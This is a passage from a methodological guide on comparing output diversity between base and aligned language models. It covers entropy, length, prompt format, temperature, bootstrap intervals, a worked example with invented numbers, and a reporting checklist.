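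The slope might be steeper for aligned models only because the relationship is steeper at low entropy for both kinds of model. On three of the four tasks, every aligned model had a lower average branching factor than every base model, so the two slopes mostly describe different ranges of entropy.

A toy calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose that in any model, an entropy of $h$ produces $m = e^h$ equally common answers with nothing in common. The average distance is then $1 - 1/m$. The regression uses the log-odds of the distance, which here are $\ln(m-1)$. Raising $h$ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the log-odds by 0.80, but raising it from 1.6 to 1.8 adds only 0.24. The slope is more than three times as steep at low entropy, although both ranges follow the same rule. Comparing base and aligned responses at similar levels of entropy would help separate the two explanations.

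Neither result establishes that aligned models convey information better. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict which response a model will give, not how much a reader learns from it. Random characters would have the highest entropy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture factual accuracy or people's preferences, and that they have not shown what causes the changes. A test of how well models convey information would have to count something like the correct and relevant facts in each response. One regression result also points the other way, since aligned models had lower semantic diversity than base models at average entropy and equal length.

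### What probabilities cannot settle

All entropy measures require the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, so outsiders can't compute them for a model that returns only text. The values also depend on the tokeniser. If one model splits text into fewer, longer tokens than another, their entropies per token tend to differ even if both are equally likely to write the same sentences. Yang and colleagues therefore compare model families only through the ratio between a base model's value and that of its aligned version, which shares its tokeniser.

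More seriously, entropy counts different wordings of the same meaning as different responses. "It started raining heavily" and "A downpour suddenly began" are separate paths through the tree, so they add as much entropy as two different explanations with the same probabilities. If an aligned model has lower entropy, its responses could vary less in wording, in ideas or in both. Grouping sampled responses by meaning can separate these cases, but it again requires a rule for deciding which responses match.

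Some of the entropy in base models also comes from text that no user would value. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, and the base version of Llama replied, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" When the prompt contained five worked examples, base models often answered and then wrote more questions and answers. The reported figures imply that the base version of Gemma averaged about 1,900 tokens per mathematics problem in that format, compared with about 320 without examples. Its aligned version averaged about 120 with the same examples. Alignment reduced total entropy by 99 per cent in this comparison, but much of the reduction came from removing text written after the answer.

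## How to run a fair comparison

### Choosing the question

Before choosing a metric, a researcher has to decide which differences between the models should count towards the result. Length is the hardest to decide on, because alignment itself usually makes answers longer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on benchmarks such as MMLU. For every model and benchmark, the tuned version wrote longer explanations for its answers. Whether answers get longer or shorter can depend on the training method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), models trained with DPO were often less concise than SFT models, while those trained with PPO tended to be more concise.

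A simple cause diagram has two paths from training to the score:

- training → length of the responses → diversity score
- training → choice of ideas and wording → diversity score

Length lies on the first path, which makes it a *mediator*. A confounder in the strict sense would have to influence both the training and the score, and responses written after training can't influence the training. Leaving length alone measures both paths together and shows how varied the responses are as people use the models. Holding length equal blocks the first path and shows how varied they are at equal length. Both comparisons are reasonable, but it is a mistake to measure both paths and then describe the whole gap as a loss of ideas.

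The two paths are also connected, because expressing more ideas usually takes more words. An answer with four tips about sleep is longer than an answer with one, so matching on length removes part of a real change in content from the measured gap, along with the effect of length itself.

Other choices also depend on the question. The table gives a reasonable set of choices for three common ones.

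| Question | Prompt format | Length | Sampling settings | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do the answers that users receive vary? | Each model's usual format | Unadjusted | Each model's recommended settings | Reported separately |
| Did training narrow the model's choices? | The same for both models | Unadjusted, then matched | Temperature 1, no top-p | Unfiltered, then filtered |
| How many different good answers will $K$ attempts produce? | The best format for each model | Unadjusted | The best settings for each model | Only good answers count |

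### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

Two models with the same base can differ in more than one training stage. The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both of which Shypula and colleagues tested, differ in developer, data and method. Comparing consecutive checkpoints from one recipe isolates the effect of a single stage, while comparing the base and final models measures the effect of the whole recipe. Either result describes only the two models compared, so a claim about DPO in general needs several training runs or model families.

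Researchers should choose the prompts before seeing any results, because some prompts produce much more uniform answers than others. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their twelve metaphor topics before collecting data. Anyone who picks a striking example afterward could easily end up with a topic that produces unusually uniform answers, such as time.

Grouping prompts by type also helps, because a loss of variety means something different in each group. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) used rules fixed in advance to build a set of 120 open-ended prompts, 80 questions with a known answer that takes a sentence or more to express, and 50 mathematics problems. A single average over all 250 prompts would be hard to interpret.

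### Crossing model with format

Base and aligned models usually receive different input formats. A *two-by-two design* separates the effect of format from the effect of training by testing each model with both formats. Studies often test only three of the four combinations. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which is about whether models can track mistaken beliefs, first gave the same prompts to base and instruction-tuned models, then retested 21 instruction-tuned models with their own chat templates. Peeperkorn and colleagues used the same three combinations to measure diversity. Neither study tested base models with a chat template.

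The invented scores below are average cosine distances. The plain format presents each question after a few example questions and answers, without special tokens.

| | Plain format | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Aligned model | 0.26 | 0.20 |

A typical study would compare the base model's score with the plain format (0.38) to the aligned model's score with the chat template (0.20) and report a gap of 0.18. There is no single correct way to divide that gap between training and the template, because the effect of training depends on the format. The gap between the models is 0.12 when both use the plain format and 0.26 when both use the chat template. If we used the first figure as the effect of training, we would attribute the remaining 0.06, a third of the reported gap, to the template, but the second figure is larger than the whole reported gap.

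The base model's score of 0.46 also needs checking, because markers that the model has rarely or never seen may lead it to write irrelevant text, which raises the distance. If many of its responses with the markers don't answer the question, the researcher should report the score but not rely on it. The plain format is then the better basis for comparing the models, although it may put the aligned model at a disadvantage. Only measuring the quality of the aligned model's answers in both formats will show whether it does.

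### Why equal temperature is not equal randomness

Giving both models the same temperature sounds like a fair rule, but the same temperature affects them differently. From the formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), a temperature of $T$ changes the odds between two tokens from $p_1/p_2$ to

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at some step, and the aligned model gives them 99 and 1 per cent. The table shows how often each model picks the less likely token.

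| Temperature | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 34% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 hardly affects the base model, but it makes the aligned model's second option about 20 times rarer. A study that samples both models at 0.6 can therefore find a larger relative gap in diversity than one that samples both at 1. The aligned model would need a temperature of about 11 to be as evenly divided as the base model at this step, which would ruin the rest of the response.

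There are three defensible ways to choose the sampling settings. The first is to use a temperature of 1 without top-p, which samples from the probabilities the model learned and so suits questions about what training changed. But it also includes the unlikely tokens that produce incoherent text, and these may affect base models more.

Each model's recommended settings suit questions about ordinary use, but part of the diversity gap between models then comes from the settings. How much depends on the metric. When Karouzos and colleagues replaced the Olmo 3 base model's recommended settings with their shared settings, average EAD fell by 18 per cent but NLI diversity by only 3 per cent. Finding that the settings have little effect on one metric therefore doesn't show that they have little effect on the others.

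The most informative option is to sample at many temperatures and plot diversity against quality. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) did this in *Control the Temperature* to compare sampling methods for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems. They drew 25 answers to each problem at each temperature, measured accuracy, and computed distinct-n over the correct answers only. The same plot can compare a base model with its aligned version. If one model's curve lies above the other's wherever the two overlap in quality, that model gives more diverse answers at the same quality. If the curves never overlap in quality, no choice of temperature makes the models comparable, and the researcher should report this.

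Two details of their method would be problems in such a comparison. Distinct-n falls as more answers enter the calculation, so a model with few correct answers gets an advantage unless the researcher scores the same number from each model. Troshin and colleagues also summarise each curve by the area under it, after adding a point at zero accuracy and zero diversity. A model with one measured point, at an accuracy of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.3, would get an area of 0.135, all of it under the line joining that point to the added one. No real setting produced that line, so the plot is more trustworthy than the area.

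### Whether a higher temperature restores lost diversity

Raising the temperature makes aligned models' responses more varied. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* found higher diversity at a temperature of 1 than at 0.1 for every training method it tested, though responses were somewhat less concise. But a temperature of 0.1 is close to always choosing the most likely token, so the result shows only that a very low temperature suppresses variety. It doesn't show whether temperatures above 1 can restore the variety that training removed.

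At temperatures above 1, quality becomes the main problem. Ahmed and Elafifi raised the temperature for a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model whose answers to open-ended questions nearly all had the same meaning. This produced a net quality loss of 0.64 points on a ten-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 0.93). *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts. For most models, the share of valid outputs stayed level up to 1.5 and collapsed beyond it. The paper explains that temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's probability distribution, but can't favour outputs that the model gives low probability.

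Generated text can also reach a target diversity score without matching the original distribution. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that text from an OLMo model was as varied as its training data, measured by entropy, at a temperature of about 1.9. At that temperature, however, more of the generated text fell outside the range of the real text, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability.

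Temperature also has little effect on variety between prompts. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested two DPO models that had been trained further on answers to a survey of values, making 10,000 predictions at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The spread of the predictions changed by at most 0.03, on a measure that was 0.50 for the most uniform model. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the spread must come from differences between prompts. The experiment is therefore evidence about across-input diversity, but only for temperatures up to 1.

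Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they sampled their aligned models at only one temperature, so their experiment can't establish this. Together, the other studies support the narrower claim that a higher temperature can raise an aligned model's diversity score, but that the added variety is often of lower quality and need not resemble the base model's.

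Testing several temperatures shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of temperature. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that models answering survey questions often gave a single answer at low temperatures and more invalid answers at high ones. Its broader conclusions held across the settings it tested, which is more persuasive than arguing for any one temperature.

### Fixing the samples, stopping rule and measures

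A fair comparison uses the same number of responses per prompt, $K$, from both models, since most metrics change with $K$. Choosing $K$ is easier with more responses than the main analysis needs. Ahmed and Elafifi generated 64 responses to each prompt and also analysed the first 4, 8, 16 and 32, which shows how a result changes with $K$ without further sampling.

The token limit should be high enough for nearly all responses to finish. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) raised its limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens when it asked models to list all their answers in one response, because the models couldn't finish within the lower limit. A base model that loops will reach any limit, so a paper should report how often each model reaches it. The stopping rule and any clean-up should also be final before scoring begins. A sensible test is to apply them to a small pilot sample from both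 models and read what they remove.

Researchers should use at least one lexical metric and one measure of content, because the two can disagree. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that when models became less uncertain about their answers to multiple-choice questions after instruction tuning, the lexical diversity of their explanations sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on the model and the metric. Naming one main measure in advance prevents a researcher from choosing whichever gives the most striking result.

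A score also needs a reference point. The best would be human-written answers to the same prompts at similar lengths. An easier option is to split one model's responses to each prompt into two halves and compare their scores. Any difference between the halves is sampling noise, so a gap between models should be clearly larger than that.

### Measuring uncertainty

Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, so 50 prompts give 6,000 pairs per model. Treating these pairs as independent measurements would make the result look far too certain, because each response appears in 15 pairs and all 120 pairs share a prompt. To find out whether a gap between models would also appear with other prompts of the same kind, the researcher has to treat each prompt as one observation, which gives a sample size of 50.

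The gap between the two models varies from prompt to prompt. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation of the true gap across prompts, and $\sigma_s$ the sampling noise in the gap measured on one prompt. With $N$ prompts, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_s^2}{N}}$$

For the same total number of responses, adding prompts usually lowers the standard error more than sampling more responses per prompt. Suppose $\sigma_p$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_s$ is 0.04 with 16 responses per prompt. The standard error for 50 prompts is then 0.0152. Sampling 32 responses per prompt roughly halves $\sigma_s^2$ but only lowers the standard error to 0.0147. Using 100 prompts with 16 responses each takes the same 1,600 responses and lowers it to 0.0108.

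A *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty without a formula. The researcher first subtracts the aligned model's score from the base model's for each prompt. These are invented cosine distances for eight prompts:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Aligned | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.325 |
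| Gap | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.075 |

The next step is to draw eight prompts at random from these eight, allowing repeats, and average their gaps. One draw might contain prompts 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with an average of 0.0875. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval, here about 0.06 to 0.09.

Pairing matters because the prompts differ so much. If the researcher resampled the two rows of scores separately, the interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.21, although the aligned model scored lower on every prompt. (Eight prompts keep the arithmetic short. A real study needs many more, because bootstrap intervals from small samples tend to be too narrow.)

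Ahmed and Elafifi resampled whole prompts 2,000 times, and Cheng and colleagues also resampled whole prompts to estimate their standard errors. Ahmed and Elafifi then repeated their main experiment with a second random seed to check that the result didn't depend on one set of samples. Neither step accounts for variation between training runs.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether DPO training narrowed a model's advice. All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher writes 200 questions and draws 64 responses to each from the base and aligned models, in both formats, at temperature 1 without top-p. A response ends when the model starts another question. The main measure is average cosine distance, and the scores for each format are in the two-by-two table. Each claim in the last column refers to answers to the same question.

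| Comparison | Questions | Base | Aligned | Gap (95% interval) | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formats | 200 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 (0.16 to 0.20) | With its usual prompt, the aligned model gives more similar answers. |
| Same plain format | 200 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) | It also does so with the same prompt as the base model. |
| Length also matched | 160 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | Its answers are more similar even at similar lengths. |
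| Quality also filtered | 120 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | Its usable answers are more similar at similar lengths. |

In the first comparison, the base model is prompted in the plain format and the aligned model in its chat template. The base model's typical answer is 80 words long, and the aligned model's is 210. When the aligned model is also prompted in the plain format, its typical answer shrinks to 150 words, so part of the original difference in length came from the format.

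To match length, the researcher pairs each base answer with an aligned answer to the same question that is within ten words of its length, using no answer twice. Only 160 questions have at least 16 such pairs. Dropping the other questions lowered the gap from 0.12 to 0.11, and matching then lowered it to 0.08.

For the last row, raters who don't know which model wrote an answer mark whether its advice is usable. The researcher keeps only the pairs in which both answers are usable, so the answers stay matched in length, and drops questions with fewer than eight such pairs. On the remaining 120 questions, the gap was 0.07 before filtering and 0.05 after. These are probably the easier questions, since the base model answered them well several times, so the last claim doesn't extend to all 200.

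Matching length before format could change how much of the original gap each appears to explain, just as the effect of training in the two-by-two table depended on the format. We therefore can't conclude that format explains a third of the gap and length a sixth.

The remaining gap of 0.05 could reflect a more uniform tone rather than fewer ideas. The researcher therefore has the raters label the main recommendation in each usable answer, then computes the effective number of recommendations per question. The base model has 3.4 and the aligned model has 3.2, a gap of 0.2 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Distinct-2 is 0.74 for the base model and 0.66 for the aligned model, and the interval for that gap excludes zero.

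Eight people also answer 40 of the questions at similar lengths. On those questions, the average distance between answers is 0.29 for people, 0.32 for the base model and 0.26 for the aligned model. People's answers are slightly more varied than the aligned model's and slightly less varied than the base model's.

The researcher can now write: "At similar length and quality, the aligned model's answers repeat more wording. We found no clear difference in the number of recommendations, but we can't rule out a loss of about 15 per cent." (The upper end of the interval, 0.5, is about 15 per cent of 3.4.) This claim is much narrower than "DPO halves diversity", which the first row alone might have suggested.

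### Reporting checklist

- State the question, and whether it concerns the models as used or at equal length.
- Name both checkpoints and every training stage between them.
- Publish the prompts, the exact input formats and the date or rule by which you fixed them.
- Give the temperature, top-p, number of responses and token limit, and how often each model reached the limit.
- Describe the stopping rule and anything you removed before scoring.
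- Show the distribution of response lengths for each model, not only the average.
- Report quality and refusal rates beside diversity.
- Report a lexical metric and a measure of content, with the embedding model or labelling rule.
- Include a human reference, or at least the difference between two halves of one model's responses.
- Give intervals from resampling whole prompts, and the number of prompts left after each filter.
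- Release the responses, so that others can score them again.
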